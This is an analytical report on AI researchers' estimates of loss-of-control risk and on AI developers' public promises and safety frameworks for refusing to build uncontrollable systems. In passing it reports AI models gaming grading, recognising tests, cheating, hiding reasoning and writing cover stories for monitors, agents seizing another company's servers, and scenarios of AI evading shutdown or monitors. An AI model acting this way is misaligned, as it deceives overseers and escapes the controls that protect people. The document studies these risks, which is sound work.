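In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey to ask directly about control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. The researchers asked 661 of them, chosen at random, for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" or a disempowerment just as severe and permanent. The median answer was 10%. Another 1,321 answered a broader question about AI causing the same outcomes for any reason. Their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

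The two medians are inconsistent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all of them combined. Fortune (2026) reports the same two medians from the 2022 survey. The gap is smaller than it looks, though, because the median doubled with a difference of only four percentage points in the share of respondents who answered at least 10% (51% on the control question and 47% on the broader one).

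Other changes in wording matter far more. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, describes an experiment in which people first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the odds of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than answers given as percentages. AI Impacts knows of only one such result and doubts it would hold up widely. Even so, nobody should treat 5% or 10% as a measurement of the risk.

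The survey is better evidence that concern is common among AI researchers. Grace and colleagues described Russell's worry that an advanced system will do exactly what people ask rather than what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Asked a separate question, 61% thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

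Critics suspect that worried people were more likely to take part in the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* points to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little thought to AI's social impact also had a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that campaigners produced the result. Self-selection can have a very large effect when organisers do not guard against it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a similar question, and the median was between 40% and 60%.

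Researchers seem much less worried about losing control when they describe their worries in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a larger survey, with a response rate of only 4%, in which 3% of respondents said their greatest worry was out-of-control AI threatening human existence and 11% said it was malicious use. The two surveys are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about harm that is already happening.

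More recent surveys have asked about catastrophes of particular sizes. In May and June 2026, a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

| AI progress up to 2030 | Median estimate by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
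|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A takeover that killed few people would not count towards these figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures from 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took further precautions. But a $100 billion loss, which a single hurricane can cause, was enough to count as catastrophic. The estimate also covered harm by people who misuse AI.

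### Four positions on whether control is possible

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would escape control and kill everyone. Developers grow models rather than design them, so a model can learn to behave well in training and still end up with aims that nobody chose. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that provide the taste without the energy. A superintelligence with many new options might depart just as far from what its training favoured, and the first failure would kill its developers before they could learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out a safe superintelligence in principle, but they think nobody is close to knowing how to build one.

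Developers, however, can test their systems in new situations and correct them, which evolution never did. Kutasov's team at Anthropic trained a model on ethical advice, and its behaviour improved in dilemmas very unlike the training examples. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that the team could still outwit the model it was correcting.

Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is less certain of disaster but expects the danger soon. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development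 continues as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks the risk for the next year alone is closer to 10% than to 1%. He says he speaks as a private citizen, not for the board.

One of his reasons is that training rewards high scores rather than real help, and models are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports two more. Models can recognise a test and change their behaviour to suit it. A capable system could also recruit human allies and set governments, companies and the public against one another, so that if a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people would not know whether the AI or the government was the problem. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence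 is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think ordinary methods can keep AI under control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is what people allow it to affect. They think a company would not put a system in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable in lesser jobs, and that the company could use audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutoffs, as it does with other machinery. These methods do not require the system to have the right aims.

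The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this argument, because the agents took access to another company's servers without anyone having decided to give it to them. But OpenAI had left out many of the precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, so the attack does not show that those precautions would have failed.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that the problem is close enough to study. He has long argued that models trained mainly on text lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence requires, and that developers will need quite different designs. In 2023 he compared worrying about superintelligence to asking in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis,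 which mathematicians have been trying to prove for more than 150 years. If confirmed, the proof would count against LeCun's claim about planning, though not his claim about understanding the physical world.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Christiano thinks there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a very different view from its panel in April and May 2026. The experts considered a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks of every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. They gave an 80% chance that such a system would exist before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does.

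Experts like these have often expected AI progress to come later than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in an earlier round, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems shortly after the survey closed. Grace and colleagues found that researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The panel's 2050 is therefore probably too late, but these errors do not show which year is right.

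People also disagree about whether a serious warning would come before a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on failures appearing first where little is at stake. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity, but others did not. The July attack was a warning. But a system that deceived its monitors well enough would give none, and Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

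The hardest disagreement to resolve is whether alignment methods will keep working as systems become more capable. Some of the most capable models cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, which gives optimists some support, but Thaman found that models with low cheating rates cheated more when tasks got harder. A researcher told Mills that systems smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many present safety methods would then stop working. Neither set of results settles the question, because both would be expected if the methods work until a system can outwit whoever grades it.

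### Open letters and anonymous employees

In October 2025, AI scientists, politicians, celebrities and religious leaders signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reports that a Future of Life Institute poll found that the public generally agreed. The signatures show how widely the worry has spread, but not how probable the signatories think a loss of control is, since someone who put the risk at 5% could sign as readily as someone who put it at 95%.

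The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, warned that AI could outpace people's ability to understand or control it, according to Aletihad's *Over 1,000 AI workers urge safeguards to slow AI development* (2026). They also asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development if necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employed by companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 and names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

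The letter asks for the ability to slow down or stop, which is different from asking to stop, and people with very different views of the danger could support it. The signatures also don't show what share of staff agree, because these companies employ many times more people than signed. Anthropic's employees risked little by signing, since their chief executive had signed too.

Mills's report of 24 November 2026 draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted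 safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

These sources' account is valuable because they may know about systems that no survey respondent has seen. But the account gives no figure for "many", outsiders cannot examine the tests, and employees who are content with their company's precautions have less reason to talk to a reporter.

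Money could bias insiders in either direction. Employees who own shares gain if investors believe that their models are extraordinarily powerful, and lose if fear leads governments to delay releases. Self-interest therefore explains a general warning about AI more easily than a claim that one's own company should stop training. Beliefs also affect who joins these companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may have better information, but people who think superintelligence is far off are also less likely to take a job building it.

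Sceptics are not a neutral group either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Some of them might worry more if they knew the arguments. But people who find the arguments unconvincing have little reason to study them, so the experts who know the arguments best will tend to be those who were persuaded.

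## What developers have promised to refuse, and the reasons they give

A refusal commitment is an AI developer's public promise not to build, or continue building, a system it could not control. Unlike researchers and employees who warn about a loss of control, the developer can decline to build the system.

A developer's promise not to build an uncontrollable AI system can settle a great deal in advance or almost nothing. For example, a promise to stop "if it becomes a problem" leaves every decision for later. A more complete promise specifies which system the developer refuses to build, what triggers the refusal, who decides that the trigger has occurred, which activity stops, and what would allow it to start again.

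The effect of a promise depends on which activity the developer agrees to stop. About 95% of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so a promise that covered only releases would not have prevented the attack.

### The Seoul commitments and later promises

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

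Most of the leading developers have therefore made the same written promise, but each chooses its own thresholds. One company might treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe as intolerable, and another only a one-in-ten chance. If a model had a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing catastrophe, the first company would have to stop, but the second would not.

The signatories also agreed to publish their thresholds by a summit in Paris in February 2025. Most of the resulting documents are called safety frameworks. Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework and Meta its Frontier AI Framework that month. OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, xAI its Risk Management Framework in August, and Google DeepMind a third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September. Companies often revise these documents. Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible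 Scaling Policy, at first included a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind, but in February 2026 the company dropped that unilateral commitment.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI worried that a race in the final stages of development would leave no time for precautions.

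At Microsoft, the promise has come mainly from Suleyman. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced a team that would build very capable AI to serve people, mostly in particular fields and with limits on its autonomy. A month later he told Bloomberg (2025) that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain safe. International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) reports that he added in the interview of 30 November 2026 that "we should stop entirely" if alignment fails, because the goal is to improve human wellbeing.

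Microsoft also published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. Under the draft, according to *微软为超级智能立规矩，强调“人比AI更重要”* (陆, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Microsoft's own models must not resist or evade human control, set their own goals, or extend a task beyond what the user could reasonably have asked for. Microsoft plans a revised version by the end of the year to guide the models it develops from 2027. A model that followed these rules would be corrigible, but Microsoft would still need a rule for what the company itself will do if training fails to produce such a model.

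| Promise | System refused | Trigger | Who judges | What stops | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A model with intolerable risks | Safeguards cannot keep risks below the company's thresholds | Each company | Development or release | Safeguards that can |
| Microsoft (Suleyman), December 2025 | One that could "run away from us" | Lack of proof that it will remain safe | No answer | Further development | Proof |
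| Microsoft (Suleyman), November 2026 | One that Microsoft cannot align | Failure to align it | No answer | Building it | No explicit answer |
| Microsoft framework, February 2025 | A model with dangerous abilities in weapons, cyberattack or autonomy | A risk that Microsoft cannot reduce enough | Microsoft executives | Development and release | Better safeguards |
| OpenAI post, November 2026 | Superintelligence that costs humanity control of its future | Reaching a capability threshold without enough safeguards | No answer | Progress past the threshold | Better safety methods and greater human abilities |
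| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | A model with "critical" abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattack or self-improvement | Reaching that level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from an internal group | Further development | Adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | OpenAI's own rival to a careful project | The other project is close to success | OpenAI | Competing | No answer |
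| Anthropic (Amodei), November 2026 | AI in general | Anthropic comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely | Anthropic | No answer beyond "stop" | No answer |
| Google DeepMind framework, September 2025 | A model at a critical capability level | An inadequate case that it is safe | Internal committees | Release, and some large-scale internal use | An adequate case |
| Meta framework, February 2025 | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack | A risk that Meta cannot reduce | Meta's leaders | Development | Safeguards that reduce it |
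| xAI framework, August 2025 | A model that lies or helps with dangerous requests too often | Failing set scores on tests | xAI | Release | Passing scores |

### How sure a developer must be

Suleyman and Amodei put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Suppose a company's researchers think there is a 70% chance that they could control their next model. Suleyman's promise of December 2025 would require them to stop, because they have not proved the model safe. Amodei's would not, because they could still believe that somebody can build AI safely. The same could be true at 30%, since his promise concerns AI in general rather than any single model. A company could shelve one model as too dangerous and start on another without his promise ever requiring it to stop developing AI.

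This difference could soon matter in practice. METR found that Anthropic's risk report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. If the evidence about a much more capable model were of the same quality, a developer that required proof of safety would have to stop, while one that required proof of danger could continue.

Amodei gives three reasons for continuing to build AI: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and developers can make it safe. His wording is strong in one respect, because he promises to stop if the third reason turns out to be false, even though many people would think the first two sufficient. He also writes that control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". This would be a far more useful trigger than a loss of belief in the whole enterprise, but he describes it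 as part of what makes AI safe and does not promise to act on it.

Suleyman's demand for proof is hard to apply literally. Nobody has a mathematical proof that a large language model is safe, so if he meant one, Microsoft has promised not to develop, for the foreseeable future, any system that might escape its control. If he meant very strong evidence, somebody must decide how strong it has to be. He also set a standard that must be met continuously, writing that a system that keeps improving would have to be contained and aligned "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". He wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer about how to guarantee safety.

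His later wording is weaker. "If we can't align it" leaves open what Microsoft should do with a system that it has neither aligned nor failed to align, which is the most likely situation. It also omits containment, which he had told Bloomberg was a red line alongside alignment. And "we won't continue" states what Microsoft will do, whereas "we should stop" states only what would be right. International Business Times has him telling companies to stop building models that they "aren't sure they can control", which would restore the stricter standard, but that is the reporter's paraphrase.

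OpenAI's trigger is more directly about control. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman propose basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. This would cover some systems that pass an alignment test but that nobody can supervise. OpenAI has not decided how hard monitoring must become before a model crosses the threshold, although it favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of capability.

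### What the written frameworks add

The frameworks are in some ways much more exact than the executives' statements. Under its framework of April 2025, OpenAI would halt further development of a model that could improve AI systems without human help until the company had specified suitable safeguards. The framework gave two signs of such a model: an AI agent that did research better than the best human scientists, and a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example was four weeks, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024. At twice the 2024 pace, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026, the same progress would take ten weeks. The estimate concerns another company and a different baseline, but it suggests how far research could accelerate before the second sign appeared.

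In the same framework, OpenAI set no threshold that would require it to stop if a model could copy itself, hide its abilities in tests or undermine safeguards. It listed these abilities, which bear more directly on control, as subjects for further research.

Google DeepMind went further on this point. Its framework describes a model aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that the company could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control. At a higher level, the company could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's written reasoning. Like Suleyman's 2025 promise, this puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe. But the company's response to the lower level is more monitoring, and for the higher level it had mostly research in progress. It did not promise to abandon a model that reached either level.

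Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which are risks from people misusing AI. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, meaning one that nobody could otherwise bring about, and Meta could not reduce the risk. The uniqueness condition narrows the promise a great deal, because it would not be met if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model.

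xAI offered the most precise trigger and the least demanding one. To limit the risk of losing control, it would release a model only if the model lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe when under pressure. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. An honest model is easier to control, but a supervisor could hardly rely on a source that misled them every other time.

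### Judges, stopping points and ways back

Every promise that specifies who decides when it applies leaves that decision to the developer. Suleyman asked in his essay how certain Microsoft could be that it would not lose control, "and who makes that assessment?", but answered neither question. OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but, as Constantin notes, the post does not name anyone to check that companies follow the rules. Under the written frameworks, the decision falls to employees or executives, who would also lose the most by declaring that the promise applies.

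Embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside a company, could help here. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. Their access lets them find out whether the company's judgement is sound, but it does not by itself give them the power to overrule it.

The promises also differ in whether they cover building a system or only releasing it. When Bloomberg asked Suleyman whether Microsoft would hold back a superintelligent product until it was confident of controlling it, he replied, "Yeah, I think that's right". A company could keep that promise and still train the system and let its own staff use it. xAI uses test scores to decide on release. Google DeepMind's reviews cover release and large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research. The frameworks of Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta also cover development.

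A developer learns what a model can do by testing it, and it can test only a model that already exists to some degree. Even a promise not to develop a system is therefore, in practice, a promise to stop when a test shows that the developer has begun to build it. If a company tests every four weeks and the model acquires a dangerous ability two days after a test, training continues for another 26 days before anyone finds out. The promise can protect people only if the system can still be contained during that time.

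Progress in safety work could end most of the refusals. OpenAI would also loosen its limits as human abilities grow. Under its 2025 framework, the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind similarly wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. These commitments are at least partly conditional on what other developers do, while Suleyman's and Amodei's statements are unilateral as written. In its November 2026 post, OpenAI states its refusal without conditions but proposes thresholds for every frontier developer to accept.

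### Developers that have not promised

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most important developers, did not sign the Seoul commitments. Both publish leading Chinese models for anyone to download. A developer that publishes a model's weights can also refuse less later, because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

Meta signed in Seoul, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined in September 2026 to join a proposal for companies to coordinate the pace of AI development. Constantin (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that Zuckerberg cited liability and competition, and that Microsoft had not publicly accepted the proposal either. A company that thinks joint action is unlawful or unwise may still set its own limit. Suleyman named Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Altman, Amodei and himself as leaders who had moved to the same view of the danger,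 but sharing that view does not commit any of them to act.

### An uncontrolled system serves nobody

The companies' simplest reason for refusing is that a system outside human control would defeat the purpose of building AI. According to IT之家's *微软AI CEO苏莱曼：我们不应创造自己无法控制的东西* (2026), Suleyman said in September 2026 that AI would lose its most basic meaning if it produced something stronger than all of humanity and impossible to control. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that month that AI is not worth pursuing if it does not help people or if people do not control it, according to 陆.

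Nadella sets two conditions, that AI should help people and that people should control it, but an AI could meet the first without the second. Small children benefit from parents they cannot control, and a superintelligence might in principle look after people in the same way. The argument for control therefore needs a further premise, that people could not count on the help continuing if they had no means of correcting it. That premise is reasonable, given how little anyone can yet prove about what a trained model will do in new situations. But it makes control valuable as a safeguard, which matters less as the danger falls, so a developer that grew confident in its alignment methods could decide that it no longer needed control.

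### Self-government

OpenAI's reason for keeping humans in control would apply even if developers were confident that an AI would decide well. Altman and Brockman write that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and they want to preserve individual agency, freedom and humanity's control of its future. Similarly, a people may prefer to govern itself even if a foreign ruler would govern it better. On this view, a superintelligence that made every decision well would still deprive people of agency and freedom.

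Amodei seems to agree. International Business Times reports that after an Axios report in November 2026 suggested he favoured handing decisions to AI, he said he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI systems. Altman warned against giving up decisions to advanced systems in the same month, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*.

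However, "people" can mean humanity or a handful of executives. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) recounts an interview in which Altman worried that a few companies or individuals would end up controlling AI and that nobody else would have a say. If a company can correct and stop its superintelligence, people control it in the ordinary sense, but almost everybody on earth might have no control over it. OpenAI's mission statement, *Built for broad benefit*, calls a future with widely shared power the safer one. Limits on capability do not bring about that future, and they could work against it if only a few companies could afford to prove they had enough safeguards to pass each threshold.

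### Benefits from narrower systems

Developers give up less by refusing to build uncontrollable AI if another kind of AI would provide most of what people want. Suleyman intends humanist superintelligence to be that alternative. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would prioritize human control over maximum capability. Suleyman expects a series of systems that each excel in one field to be easier to align and contain than one system that excels at everything.

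His main example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors diagnosed about 20% and ordered more expensive tests. The comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because the 21 doctors worked without textbooks, colleagues or online searches, which a doctor with a baffling patient would use. The result is still good evidence that AI can be extremely useful in one field without the freedom to pursue its own goals.

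Other parts of the plan are not narrow. Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, work and feel supported, and such a companion would probably have to cover almost every subject. Microsoft already offers an agentic coding model, and a system that can write software could use that skill in most other fields. Specialisation also gives no protection if the speciality is dangerous. A system that excelled only at breaking into computers would be narrow but very hard to contain.

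Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, would remove an AI's agency instead of its breadth. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with broad knowledge but no goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. A researcher might ask how likely a compound is to shrink a tumour, and the system would estimate the probability without trying to shrink the tumour.

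Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guard for AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if the chance were too high. With a limit of 0.1%, for example, the program would block an action with an estimated 0.4% chance of serious harm. The guard would be only as reliable as these estimates, so if it were confidently wrong about a new kind of attack, it would let the attack through.

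Agency is also easy to put back. A program that repeatedly prompted the system for the next command and ran each answer would turn it into an agent. The design lets a developer avoid creating a dangerous agent by accident, but the developer must still choose not to create one on purpose. Refusing would be a considerable sacrifice, because agents that finish work by themselves are among the industry's main products. Someone who accepts Bengio's argument therefore has good reason to think that humanity could do without such agents, but much less reason to think that a company could.

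### Aligned and still beyond control

Altman and Brockman's most distinctive reason is that alignment might not be enough even if it succeeds. Faisal (2026) quotes their argument in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. The argument resembles Aguirre's case about speed and complexity, and it explains why OpenAI wants to limit the gap between people and the system as well as improve alignment.

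Losing control of an AI system might be bad even if the system were perfectly aligned and did what people wanted. One possible reason is that people would have lost the ability to govern themselves, though this argument depends on the value of self-government. Another is that they could never confirm that the system was perfectly aligned, since a system that was 99% aligned might look the same to supervisors who understood neither. The second reason is stronger for practical purposes because it does not require anyone to value control for its own sake.

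Altman and Brockman treat human control as a reason to build AI as well as a reason to limit it. They think it is imperative to keep building smarter systems, which are already speeding up science and strengthening defences against cyberattack. Their promise therefore allows superintelligence to be built, as long as the gap between it and people remains one that people can manage.

### What companies gain by promising

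Critics suspect that the promises serve to attract staff, win customers or shape regulation. There is good evidence for the first. *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025) defines humanist superintelligence, advertises jobs in five areas, and ends by inviting readers to get in touch "if this sounds like a project for you". Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presents the launch as an attempt to catch up in a crowded race and quotes Suleyman on hiring people with more experience of fundamental research.

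Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this works as he describes, a promise made partly to attract staff could still make people safer. Employees who joined because of the promise would also have reason to protest if the company broke it. But this account comes from the person who does the recruiting. It also concerns practices that candidates can see in operation, whereas a company gives up nothing by copying a promise to stop in circumstances that have not arisen.

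Suleyman also linked the promise to Microsoft's reputation. He told Bloomberg that the company had earned its customers' trust over fifty years by being careful, and that setting out a vision of humanist superintelligence was part of staying careful. Fortune (2025) judged that talk of superintelligence, from Microsoft and others, was for now "better marketing than science". The code of conduct won some goodwill, including from Reece (2026), a software developer who liked its opening premise that "people matter more than AI".

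Microsoft also has a commercial interest in giving businesses more control over the AI models they use. Compton (2026), in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*, reports that Nadella coupled his remarks with a call for such control, so customers could take "control" to mean either human control over AI or their own control over the models they use. In 陆's account, Nadella argued that no company should depend on a single model provider. That principle suits Microsoft's business, which includes selling companies the means to build on many models.

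A promise is easiest for a company to make when it is far from having to keep it. When Suleyman made his in late 2025, Microsoft had only recently gained the freedom to pursue such systems, after revising its agreement with OpenAI. He also said at the time that he saw no sign of AI systems improving themselves or operating autonomously, and that he expected those abilities in five to ten years. By July 2026, agents at OpenAI were organising attacks over several days, and Suleyman's language was as firm as before. This is some evidence against the suspicion that he would speak of stopping only while the danger was remote, though it would be stronger if Microsoft had been running the agents.

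Four consumers filed an antitrust complaint in San Francisco in September 2026, alleging that the campaign to slow AI development was an agreement among competitors to hold back improvements to their products. Constantin notes that the complaint named four rival companies but not Microsoft. On the day of the filing, Suleyman told CNBC that the industry's change of attitude was responsible, not self-interested, and that regulation was not a nasty word.

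The laws that companies ask for can be read as evidence of sincerity or of self-interest. Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. These would restrict Anthropic, and a company that merely wanted to be left alone would not propose them. But Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so requiring them would burden it less than a rival that had none. Self-interest can explain why a company favours one rule over another, but it doesn't make the rule a bad one. In none of these cases can we tell from the motive whether the company would keep its word, because companies can make the same promise for money or from conscience.

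### The charge of vagueness

The promises' vague wording is a more serious weakness. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, called the principles in OpenAI's post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He has a point, since the limit would move as methods improve and nobody has chosen where it starts, so it does not yet forbid anything. Constantin lists three gaps: where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, and what would happen to a company that did not. Suleyman's and Amodei's statements leave at least as much unspecified.

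OpenAI describes its post as a starting point for shared standards. The best defence of the companies is that nobody can yet know where to put the thresholds. The research supports this. Engels and colleagues' estimates of how well a weaker overseer could manage a stronger system varied widely from game to game, and METR's figure for Anthropic's acceleration depended heavily on the method of analysis. A limit based on one of these numbers might stop harmless work or permit something dangerous. Companies might learn to train models that scored just below it, as xAI's threshold for lying would allow. A foolish limit could also discredit the idea of having limits.

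This is a good reason not to demand a correct number, but a weaker reason not to demand any number at all. Mountaineers often agree before they set out that they will turn back at two o'clock, wherever they are. The exact minute is arbitrary, but they fix a time in advance because they expect to judge badly near the summit, when they are tired and have almost arrived. A developer on the verge of superintelligence, with rivals close behind and a great deal of money at stake, would be in much the same state of mind.

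Ignorance about thresholds does not explain the other gaps either. On the day Suleyman spoke, Microsoft could have named the person who can halt its training, said whether the halt covers use by its own staff, and let an outsider decide when work may resume. None of these steps requires a company to know how capable a dangerous model would be.

A developer could also use a trigger that measures control directly instead of inferring it from capability. It could regularly hide examples of sabotage among its agents' work and promise to stop training more capable models if its monitors missed more than one in twenty. It could also promise to have an embedded assessor run the test, and to resume training only after the assessor had seen the miss rate fall again. The one-in-twenty threshold would be arbitrary, and a sufficiently clever model might recognise the planted cases. The developer could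 change the threshold as it learned more, as long as it did so publicly and before the test result was known. The promise might still be too weak, but outsiders could tell when the company had broken it.

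## What companies did when their promises were tested

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models by how dangerous their abilities were and required a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), for each step. Until early 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The commitment applied regardless of what rivals did.

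Anthropic promised only a delay. In the wording PC Gamer quotes, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

For more than two years, the promise was fairly easy to keep. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to build better classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block help with chemical or biological weapons. These were part of the ASL-3 safeguards, which the company introduced for the relevant models in May 2025 at a cost it considered reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's.

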